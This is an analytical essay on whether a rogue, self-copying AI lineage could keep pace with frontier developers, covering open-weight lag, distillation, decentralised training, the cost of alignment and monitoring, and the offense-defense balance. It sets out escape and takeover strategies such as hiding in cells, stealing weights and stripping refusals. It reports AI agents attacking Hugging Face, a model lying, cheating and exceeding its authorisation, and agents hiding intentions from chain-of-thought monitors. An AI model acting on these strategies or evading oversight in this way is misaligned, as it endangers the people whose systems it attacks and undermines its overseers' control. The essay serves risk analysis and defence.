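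A rogue lineage that stole North Korea's takings for 2026 could afford even the most expensive training run in the table. But it would have to keep tens of thousands of chips running in one place for months without being stopped, and it would earn nothing from the new model until training finished. The hundred cells would need 2.5 years to repeat Grok 4's training, and the frontier would rise by about 35 points in that time at its current pace.

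Kimi K2.5 is harder to reconcile with the expectation that rogue AI will stay far behind. Its developer, Moonshot, nearly matched GPT-5's score within six months, using about an eleventh of the computation. A rogue lineage wouldn't even have to pay the $8 million cost, because Moonshot lets anyone download the model.

### Waiting for the next open release

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to gain 8 points, so the lag depends a good deal on how it is measured.

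The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). For each open model, he counts the days between the first public availability of a closed model that scored as well and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Most of the other large open releases he lists since 2024 were also roughly two to six months behind.

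An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 3 December nobody had released a better open model than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its lag had grown to 93 days. If the best open models arrive every three months and are four months behind on release, a lineage that always switches to the latest one would be between four and seven months behind. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

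Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap measured at four months would really be nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of those companies may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

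It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit that makes Firefox. Mozilla used METR's measure, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. It found that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This seems doubtful. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which is no sign of convergence.

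For a lineage that survives by breaking into computers, the lag in hacking ability matters more than the average lag across all skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

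Later results do not show the cyber lag shrinking further. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model's developer, Z.ai, reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on a test of finding known weaknesses but trailed both on a test of exploiting them. The apparent lag can therefore range from nothing to more than half a year, depending on the test. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

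All these comparisons assume that the user can run the best open model, and many rogue copies could not. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests serving it on at least 64 chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server is 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the frontier within a year. A cell with a rack of rented servers might be half a year behind, while copies on home computers would be closer to a year.

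### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In *distillation*, a developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The weaker model gets worked examples that would take experts a long time to write.

This costs much less than training from scratch. Suppose a lineage collects a billion tokens of answers and trains a 27-billion-parameter model on them. This takes 6 × 27 billion × 1 billion operations by the rule of thumb used earlier, or about 1.6 × 10²⁰, which is a 15,000th of the computation for the original training. Six chips, with enough memory to hold the model while it trains, would finish in under a day. The answers would cost $25,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens. At that price, the $600,000 of computing that attackers took from METR's account would have paid for 24 billion tokens.

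A model trained on a stronger model's answers usually ends up weaker than its teacher. It learns mainly what the examples cover, and a small model may be unable to learn everything a large one can do. This kind of training, called distillation, can therefore bring a rogue lineage closer to the frontier in a few chosen skills but is unlikely to take it past. The company that runs the stronger model may also notice someone collecting large numbers of answers, unless the lineage spreads its questions over many accounts.

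A lineage could also improve by training an existing model further, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from *post-training*, the training that follows the long first run on huge amounts of text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of the expensive first run for free. But Z.ai describes its method as scaling up post-training, so matching it could still take far more compute than a small cell has.

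In the forum discussion about defenders with frontier models, one participant suggested that a powerful model that briefly controlled a data centre could distil its hacking skills into a model small enough to run on ordinary machines, and hide copies of it in many places before anyone cut the power. The participant also imagined the powerful model sabotaging AI development elsewhere. The defenders' advocate found the sabotage hard to believe, because developers surely keep offline copies of their frontier models and could use them for defence once the data centre was back under control.

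### When training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation, but they disagree about how fast this *algorithmic efficiency* improves. The table shows how the cost of training a capability that costs $500 million today would fall at three possible rates of improvement.

| Yearly improvement | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $10 million |
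|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $167 million | $56 million | 3.6 years |
| 6-fold | $83 million | $14 million | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | $31 million | $2 million | 1.4 years |

A thief would need about 46 cryptocurrency hacks of median size to get $10 million. At the highest rate, a lineage with modest funds could pay for today's frontier in about a year and a half. At the lowest rate, it would have to wait well over three years, giving everyone else more than twice as long to prepare.

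The three models in the cost table show why estimates differ. The computation used to reach a score of about 148 fell 86-fold in the half year between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, but only 11-fold when measured from GPT-5, which was released a month after Grok 4. Neither ratio is a credible rate of progress. Grok 4's developer may have used more computation than the score required. A later developer can also use less computation in training by distilling from stronger models, which outsiders can easily mistake for a better method. Some improvements may also save much more computation in very large training runs than in the small ones that a rogue lineage could manage.

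Cheaper training also helps the biggest spenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an *access effect*, which lets more people afford a given capability, from a *performance effect*, which lets those with the most compute get better results from it. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, and everyone else gets it later.

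The two effects lead to different conclusions about the lag. If the frontier developer spends C on a model, the lineage can spend B, and efficiency improves a-fold each year, the lineage can match that model after

ln(C/B) / ln a

years. For C = $500 million and B = $10 million, this gives the last column of the table. But C also rises. Suppose that frontier spending grows 2.5-fold a year while the lineage's budget stays at $10 million. Its lag then grows by ln 2.5 / ln a each year, which is 10 months at the 3-fold rate, 6 months at the 6-fold rate and 4 months at the 16-fold rate. The lineage falls further behind at all three, although it reaches any fixed level of ability much sooner at the highest one. The dispute about efficiency thus matters far more for when a poor lineage could do some particular harm than for whether it would draw level with the incumbents.

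This case also favours the lineage because it assumes the lineage has access to the latest methods, many of which leading laboratories keep secret.

### Training on scattered machines

Chips training a model together normally exchange corrections after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model of 27 billion parameters, one exchange would take seven minutes at one gigabit per second and 12 hours on a home connection uploading at 10 megabits per second, so scattered chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

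*Decentralised training* reduces this problem by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023) used eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though its models were tiny by current standards. If sites exchanged results every 500 steps and each step took 10 seconds, a site would work for 83 minutes between exchanges. A seven-minute exchange would add little to that time, but a 12-hour exchange would still leave the site idle most of the time. So the method might suit rented servers in many cities, but it would work badly on hijacked home computers.

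Memory is another obstacle. In this method each site has to hold the whole model, which takes six 80 GB chips for a model with 27 billion parameters and 200 for one with a trillion. Even one of Wijk's 160-chip cells would be too small for the trillion-parameter model.

A hundred sites with six chips each could train the smaller model from scratch in about four months if nothing went wrong, but the lineage could download a model of that size in minutes. Decentralised training would be more useful for post-training, where the lineage could teach a downloaded model skills that no developer had released. But the cells would have to stay in regular contact, so defenders who found one could look for the others by following its traffic. The lineage would then lose much of the protection it gets from hiding in separate cells.

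### The same weights on fewer chips

Two users with identical weights can get very different results if one has more chips. A model that uses more computation on a problem can reason for longer, try several approaches and check its work. Researchers call the resulting improvement *inference scaling*.

*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. Rerunning its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens raised that task length to 10.5 hours. The length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the effect of the larger budget equaled about 10 months of progress. Some of the gain may have come from luck, since the model got another try only at tasks it had failed. Even so, the budget's effect could be larger than the whole lag of open-weight models behind the frontier.

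Ten million tokens are not expensive. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A rogue copy could afford a long attack on one target. It would have more trouble attacking thousands of targets or retrying until an unlikely attack worked. The $336 that one chip costs for a week would pay for seven runs with GLM-5.2, while a company spending $1 million a week could pay for almost 22,000.

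If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and a hundred give more than 99%. Open models are cheaper to run, which makes up for some of a rogue lineage's disadvantage in the number of attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, so the same money bought about two and a half times as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

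Extra tokens do not always help. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. A poor lineage still gets less than a rich company from the same model, but beyond some point more chips may add little for either.

### Whether the lag gives useful warning

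AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can see what those models do several months before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models stay four to seven months behind, comparable ones would appear between August and November. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

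The opposing view is that the lag stops mattering once an open model is good enough to spread and do harm, however far ahead the frontier is. Some evidence already supports this. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, but failed to do so for Chrome. Axios mentions that people used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Air and colleagues found in their self-copying experiment that open models were getting better at replicating in step with the frontier, and they expect these models to keep improving.

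Open models may also be good enough to earn money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. This makes it more plausible that a rogue lineage could earn enough to sustain itself, though competition would still limit its income.

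Which view is right depends on whether the target's defenses improve. If a computer is neglected, a six-month lag only delays the attack by six months, and after that it doesn't matter how far ahead the frontier is. If its owners keep using the best models to fix weaknesses, a lineage that stays six months behind may never get in.

Preparation time also helps defenders only if they can act within it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release, Papadatos, who points out that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can. But defenders can also use open models immediately. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

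The lag could also be shorter than tests of the bare model suggest. The forum participant who worried about distillation claimed that specialised supporting software reliably advances a model by about six months. If so, a lineage with very good tools could make up most of the lag on the tasks that matter to it, at least against opponents without equally good tools.

### If open releases stopped, or a lineage stole a frontier model

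Developers sometimes hold open models back. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. Axios adds that only selected security partners got early access. By November the weights were widely available. If the delayed model is the best open one, the delay adds to a rogue lineage's lag, but only until another developer releases one as good. A voluntary agreement among American companies would therefore achieve little unless Chinese developers joined it. According to The Next Web, the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks doesn't cover open models.

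If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models, a lineage that began 8 ECI points behind would be about 36 points behind after two years at the frontier's current pace. That is roughly the gap between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The lineage could still improve its tools, but it would gain new abilities mainly by distilling closed models, so its progress would depend heavily on how well the companies selling access to those models checked their customers. It would also keep its existing abilities, so a model that can already break into neglected computers could still do so two years later if nobody had repaired them.

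If a rogue lineage stole the weights of a frontier model instead of using open ones, its lag would immediately fall to zero. If open releases continue as they do now, this advantage would be fairly short-lived, because a comparable model would be free to download within about four to seven months. The advantage would last longer if the stolen model were unreleased. In either case, the lineage's opponents could run the same model on far more chips.

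The theft would matter much more if open releases had stopped. A lineage that had fallen 36 points behind would close the whole gap at once, and no open model would be released a few months later to match the stolen one. A ban on open releases would therefore make each closed model's weights more valuable to a thief.

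## Whether staying aligned slows the incumbents down

A rogue lineage that follows open releases stays behind only if frontier companies keep improving their models. These companies also face an alignment tax, because keeping their models obedient takes time and money and sometimes makes the models less capable.

Wiktionary traces the phrase "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of AI. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that alignment adds significant development time.

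LessWrong's *alignment tax* expects the tax to fall between two extremes. Nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned AI if the tax were zero. If it were as high as possible, an aligned AI would be useless, and developers would have to choose between an unaligned one and none at all.

The tax has at least six parts.

| Part of the tax | What the incumbents give up |
|---|---|
| Extra training and testing | Compute and researchers' time, and sometimes ability |
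| Monitoring | Compute for the systems that watch the AI |
| Human approval | Time, while the AI waits for a person |
| Refused tasks | Sales, and help that users legitimately needed |
| Delayed releases | Revenue, and an earlier start on the next model |
| Means that a law-abiding actor will not use | Quick ways to get resources or stop an opponent |

Human approval may become the slowest step as AI gets faster. If an agent finishes a job in ten minutes and then waits an hour for approval, the wait is six sevenths of the total time. Some coding tools require a person's approval before they run a command, and Air and colleagues turned this requirement off in their self-copying experiment so that the agents could work alone. A company can require approval only for risky steps, but it then has to identify those steps correctly.

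The last part of the tax matters most on machines that the incumbents don't own. A rogue copy can break into a stranger's computer without permission, but a security team that finds it there usually needs the owner's consent or a court order to remove it.

### A single loss and slower growth

Suppose the incumbents have 100,000 times the resources of a rogue lineage. If staying aligned made half of those resources useless, they would still have 50,000 times as much. If both sides then grew at the same rate, that ratio would not change.

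Slower growth is more dangerous because the loss compounds. Suppose the lineage doubles its resources every 9 months and the incumbents grow one-fifth more slowly. Their yearly growth rates then differ by about 0.185, and the lineage reaches parity after

ln(100,000) / 0.185 ≈ 62 years

Losing half of the resources at the start as well would bring this forward by less than four years.

A temporary halt has a limited effect. If the incumbents stopped growing for six months while the lineage kept doubling every 9 months, the lineage would grow by a factor of 2^(6/9), or about 1.6. The incumbents would still have about 63,000 times as much. They would lose the whole lead only after about 25 such halts.

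Whether using money or compute to keep AI aligned slows a company's growth depends on how the company would otherwise have used it. If the company buys new chips at the same rate as before, a monitor that uses a fixed share of them lowers its output but not its growth rate. If the company would have used that share to develop better models or earn money for more chips, its growth slows too.

In his strategy-stealing post, Christiano wrote that a one-time advantage for unaligned AI would not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied in the comments that people could still lose much of the universe's potential value because of it. Dai's point matters if the aim is to keep as much of the future as possible, but it matters less for containing a rogue lineage, since a lead of 50,000 to 1 should be nearly as useful as one of 100,000 to 1.

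### What safety training and monitoring cost

*Safety training* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Researchers can test the same model before and after this training to see whether it performs worse. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method, defines the tax of safety training as any drop in reasoning performance from the original model.

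Researchers have found that alignment training can reduce a model's abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and others in which training on people's ratings of a model's answers made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. Huang and others gave a reasoning model two kinds of safety training, and the more effective one also reduced its general ability more.

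The survey goes further and defines the tax as something that safety training "inevitably" causes, which seems too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) looks at several kinds of experiment on the trade-off and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

Developers also have ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, such as using shorter examples of safety reasoning or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificial text to the data for a model's first long training run. This improved the model's alignment, had only a marginal effect on its general abilities, and required no new algorithm.

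Ordinary tests can underestimate how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness, because they rarely trigger that training. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore used harmless questions that look risky. They compared four open-weight models with altered versions that had lost most of their tendency to refuse, and had another AI judge which answer was more useful.

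Refusals explained most of the altered models' advantage on the hardest set of questions, but little of it on the other two. There, both versions usually answered, but the safety-trained one tended to give less practical detail and cover fewer points. The gap was mostly larger in other languages than in English, even in Chinese, for which models have plenty of training data.

These results measure how often the judge preferred the altered model, not how much better its answers were, so they can't be converted into a percentage of lost ability. The loss is probably smaller on everyday work. But security work involves many harmless questions that look risky, so people defending computers against rogue AI may be affected more than most users.

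The burden of monitoring is easier to measure. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, separate systems that check conversations for dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the new version, reports that these drawbacks limited how widely the first version could be used.

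Anthropic's new version adds only about 1% to computing costs, much less than the old one did. A detector that needs very little compute screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, and a classifier that needs more compute examines only the suspicious ones. In a month of real use, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It was also harder to get around than the old version.

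OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents uses more compute. The company estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. This system also starts with detectors that need little compute, but automated investigators then search an agent's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, theft or sabotage.

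A company that monitored all its inference with this overhead would have about 83% of its compute left for the work itself. If its compute doubled every 9 months, it would make up the loss in less than two and a half months. OpenAI's figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because the two systems detect different things. But the fall in Anthropic's overhead suggests that OpenAI's could fall too.

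Developers may also have to choose models that are easier to monitor. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and a monitor that reads this *chain of thought* catches much more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions and answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can do about as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more inference compute and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

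### The pauses of 2026

The cost of compute doesn't include delays, and the leading companies had several in 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI also said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

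In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after one of them gained limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, and NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that it restarted without internet access. This restriction could eventually slow OpenAI more than the 11-day pause did, if models need the live internet to learn some kinds of work.

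OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected model as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers therefore waited roughly two to seven weeks longer, depending on the planned October release date.

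Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. Dario Amodei said no incident had caused the delay (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had also paused general releases of new advanced models, and Amodei described the delays as costly (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

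Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and it attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

All of these delays are short. The frontier is currently advancing by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. The average gap between open and closed models is 8 points. The actual effect on the frontier was probably smaller than 1.6 points, because the companies did not all stop at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while Anthropic was holding back its next training run.

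Delays that recur with every model would matter much more. The table assumes that frontier developers would otherwise produce a new generation every 26 weeks, and that they all add the same delay to each one. In it, open models start 8 points behind and keep gaining 14 points a year.

| Delay added to each generation | How much the frontier slows | Frontier gain per year | Time until open models catch up |
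|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 13.0 points | 8 years |
| 6 weeks | 19% | 11.4 points | 3 years |
| 60 days | 25% | 10.5 points | 2.3 years |
| 90 days | 33% | 9.4 points | 1.7 years |

The incumbents have a huge lead in chips and money but only a few months' lead in models. A slowdown of about one-fifth would take 62 years to erase a 100,000-fold lead in resources, but it could erase the lead in capability in about three years.

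The table probably overstates the danger. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its researchers can keep working on the next model with help from older ones. Open-model developers also learn from frontier models, so they would probably slow down too. Even if open models caught up, a rogue lineage would have far fewer chips to run them on.

Amodei wants laws that block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Because the rule would apply to every company, careful companies would no longer lose customers to careless ones. But it would also slow the whole frontier, and a rogue lineage would ignore it. Whether the lineage gained on the frontier would then depend largely on whether the rule also covered the open models that the lineage downloads.

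### Safety work that makes better products

Some safety work makes models more useful, so the tax is negative. *CoT Monitoring* reports that when researchers made a chain-of-thought monitor part of the training reward, agents under light pressure from the monitor became both more capable and better aligned. This is plausible, because a model that earns its reward by cheating on a programming test is not learning to program.

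When training put too much pressure on the chain of thought, the agents learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Developers may therefore have to avoid training directly on the chain of thought so that monitors can still use it to detect the agents' intentions. The same method can have a negative alignment tax at first and a positive one later.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were also partly commercial. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. A business that lets an AI work alone on its accounts wants both, so OpenAI might have had to fix these faults even if it cared only about sales.

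The September pause may also have helped people outside OpenAI. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and the agents found unknown weaknesses in open-source software. OpenAI reported these to the software's maintainers, so anyone who installs the fixes is safer. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems during its delay. The incumbents would need to do much of this work to keep rogue AI out, even if their own models were perfectly loyal.

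### What a rogue AI pays instead

A rogue AI avoids safety tests and approval queues, but it has to hide, and it has to replace the copies it loses. In the earlier example, where a copy rented compute for $1.50 an hour, hiding and replacement added 50 cents an hour if each copy lasted a week. Compute then made up three quarters of the lineage's spending. If each copy lasted only a day, the added costs rose to $2.28 an hour and compute's share fell to 40%.

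Those prices are mostly invented, but the comparison with OpenAI is still useful. A company that spends an extra 20% on monitoring gets about 83 cents' worth of working compute from each dollar of its inference budget. The lineage in the example gets less than that whether its copies last a week (75 cents) or a day (40 cents).

A rogue AI also has no access to courts, so it cannot sue a hosting company that takes its payment and then switches off the server. It would have trouble getting a bank loan or signing a long contract for cheaper chips, so it would mostly have to pay in advance at short-term prices. A legitimate AI company can sue, borrow, sign long contracts and spread the cost of a new data centre over years.

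A rogue AI's partners would be hard to trust. Someone who rents servers for it could steal its money or report it to the police, and might charge extra for the risk of prison. Criminals sometimes solve this problem by building a reputation under a false name. A rogue AI could do the same, but each deal under that name would give investigators more to trace.

Even a rogue AI's own copies would have to be careful with one another, because defenders who captured one could use its passwords to send false messages to the rest. Separate cells of copies can protect themselves by communicating less, but they then lose the benefits of sharing money and discoveries.

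### A rogue AI's own alignment problem

If a lineage keeps its original weights, every copy starts out much like the first, but the lineage falls further behind each year. If it trains or downloads a better model, it has to make sure the new model pursues the old one's aims. Developers face this problem with their own models, and they have more chips, time and researchers to work on it.

A rogue AI training its successors could use some of the developers' work. Published methods for making a model follow instructions may work for anyone who controls the training. An AI whose only aim is money or more copies of itself may also pass on its aims more easily than people can. But its most capable successors would be the hardest to check, just as a company's most capable models are.

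Successors that don't share the lineage's aims might still cooperate if they benefited from doing so. People work with strangers on this basis, but it depends on someone enforcing the bargain, and a successor with its own weights, money and servers could leave.

Rogue AI could keep spreading even if its copies became disloyal to the original. If natural selection worked on the copies as Segerie expected, variants that ignored the original's aims could multiply as well as any others. They would then compete for the same neglected machines and be less able to carry out a common plan. But the original AI's loss of control wouldn't help the people whose computers the copies infected.

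A lineage may also inherit restraints from the company that trained its model. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to copy itself in 77 of 124 runs, or 62%. It needed about 14 attempts for each working copy, or about five if those refusals are excluded.

The researchers gave those instructions, but a rogue AI would face a similar difficulty if it set up a fresh copy of an open-weight model and told it to break into a hospital. The copy might refuse the rogue AI just as it would refuse a person. Each refusal wastes time and computing power, and a copy that refused to commit crimes would also earn less.

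These restraints are fairly weak protection. The newer and smaller Qwen3.6-27B refused in 11 of 59 runs, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B refused in none of 31. A lineage could choose whichever model refused least often. It could also alter a model as Yoon and colleagues did in their study, by editing the weights to remove a single internal pattern linked to refusal, which leaves most of the model's abilities intact. Refusals would mainly slow a lineage that had not yet learned to remove them.

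### When the incumbents pay more

Measurements so far suggest that staying aligned slows the incumbents less than hiding from attentive opponents would slow a rogue lineage. Monitoring takes between 1% and 20% of the compute it covers, and the known pauses lasted weeks. Even if the incumbents lost half of their resources, they would still have far more than a rogue lineage. Alignment could slow the incumbents much more if future models were much harder to align than current ones, and measurements on today's models are weak evidence about whether they will be.

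The comparison changes on neglected machines, where a rogue copy may run for months without anyone looking for it. It needs few resources for hiding or replacement, and the owner pays for the electricity. Defenders still have to ask permission to remove it. The incumbents probably bear the greater burden on these machines, although most are slow computers that can run only small models.

Defenders can lose even with far more compute if rogue agents can finish an attack in minutes and the defending AI has to wait an hour for a person's approval. To shorten the wait in emergencies, defenders could approve some responses in advance, such as disconnecting an infected machine, and keep people in charge of decisions that are harder to reverse.

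If staying aligned kept slowing the incumbents down, they could lose their lead in capability sooner than their other leads. If every frontier developer delayed every generation while others kept releasing open models, a rogue lineage could catch up within a few years by running those models, without training any of its own. A delay that makes the incumbents' own AI more reliable may still be worthwhile, because a frontier model that turned against its developer would have far more chips within reach than a lineage running on downloaded weights.

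## Whether a small force can defeat a large one

A much weaker rogue AI could badly harm the incumbents even if they kept their whole lead in chips, money and models. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio considers the claim, close to LeCun's, that good AIs would beat bad ones because most people are good. He doubts that a well-meaning owner is enough to make an AI behave well. He also thinks a minority of rogue AIs could beat a majority of good ones, because an attacker can choose a method that is hard to defend against. For instance, a deadly first strike might leave defenders no time to use their greater resources.

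In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio agrees that a large and varied set of safe AIs should help against a rogue one of similar ability, though he would not rely on this alone. He worries most that somebody will find a better algorithm, train a model with it at full scale and produce an AI far ahead of the rest. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, which would build defensive AI and share their progress. If one laboratory produced a rogue AI, it would face several good ones at least as capable. Unlike LeCun, who favours open development, Bengio wants the laboratories to keep their defensive methods secret so that a rogue AI cannot study them.

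People often express this worry by saying that an attacker has to succeed only once while defenders have to succeed everywhere. *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world* applies the idea to whole fields of defence, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. If an attacker can take over by winning in any one field, strong defences in the others do not help. If the defences in five such fields each have a 95% chance of holding and fail independently, the chance that all five hold is only 77%.

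But in many attacks, the attacker must also get a long series of steps right. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the 32 steps. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting someone, only about 19% of attacks would reach the end unnoticed. The defender can stop such an attack by noticing any one step, if somebody is watching and can act in time.

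### When both sides get stronger

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment in the same proportion. One of their examples is a border wall. Attackers can go around half a wall, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful. A defender can therefore gain when both sides double their spending.

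They find a similar pattern in software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the people who could fix it do not. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defenders find D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) / N

If both sides search equally hard, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found rises until each side has found half of all the flaws, then falls to zero. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defenders have already found most of the flaws the attacker finds.

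The table applies the formula to a system with 1,000 flaws. It compares an attacker as strong as the defenders with one that finds one flaw for every hundred they find.

| Flaws the defenders find | Zero-days, equal attacker | Zero-days, attacker with 1% of the effort | Chance that the weaker attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 500 | 250 | 2.5 | 97% |
| 900 | 90 | 0.9 | 61% |
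| 990 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A hundredfold advantage reduces the weaker attacker's number of zero-days a hundredfold, but it does much less to stop that attacker from having at least one until the defenders have found nearly every flaw. This is a fairly serious problem for the resource argument if one flaw is enough for an attack, though some attacks need more. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site, used four zero-days in Windows. At the halfway point in the table, the weaker attacker would have four or more only about a fifth of the time.

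Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders. New software hurts the defenders by adding flaws, and AI now writes a lot of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would have a decisive advantage if defenders could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

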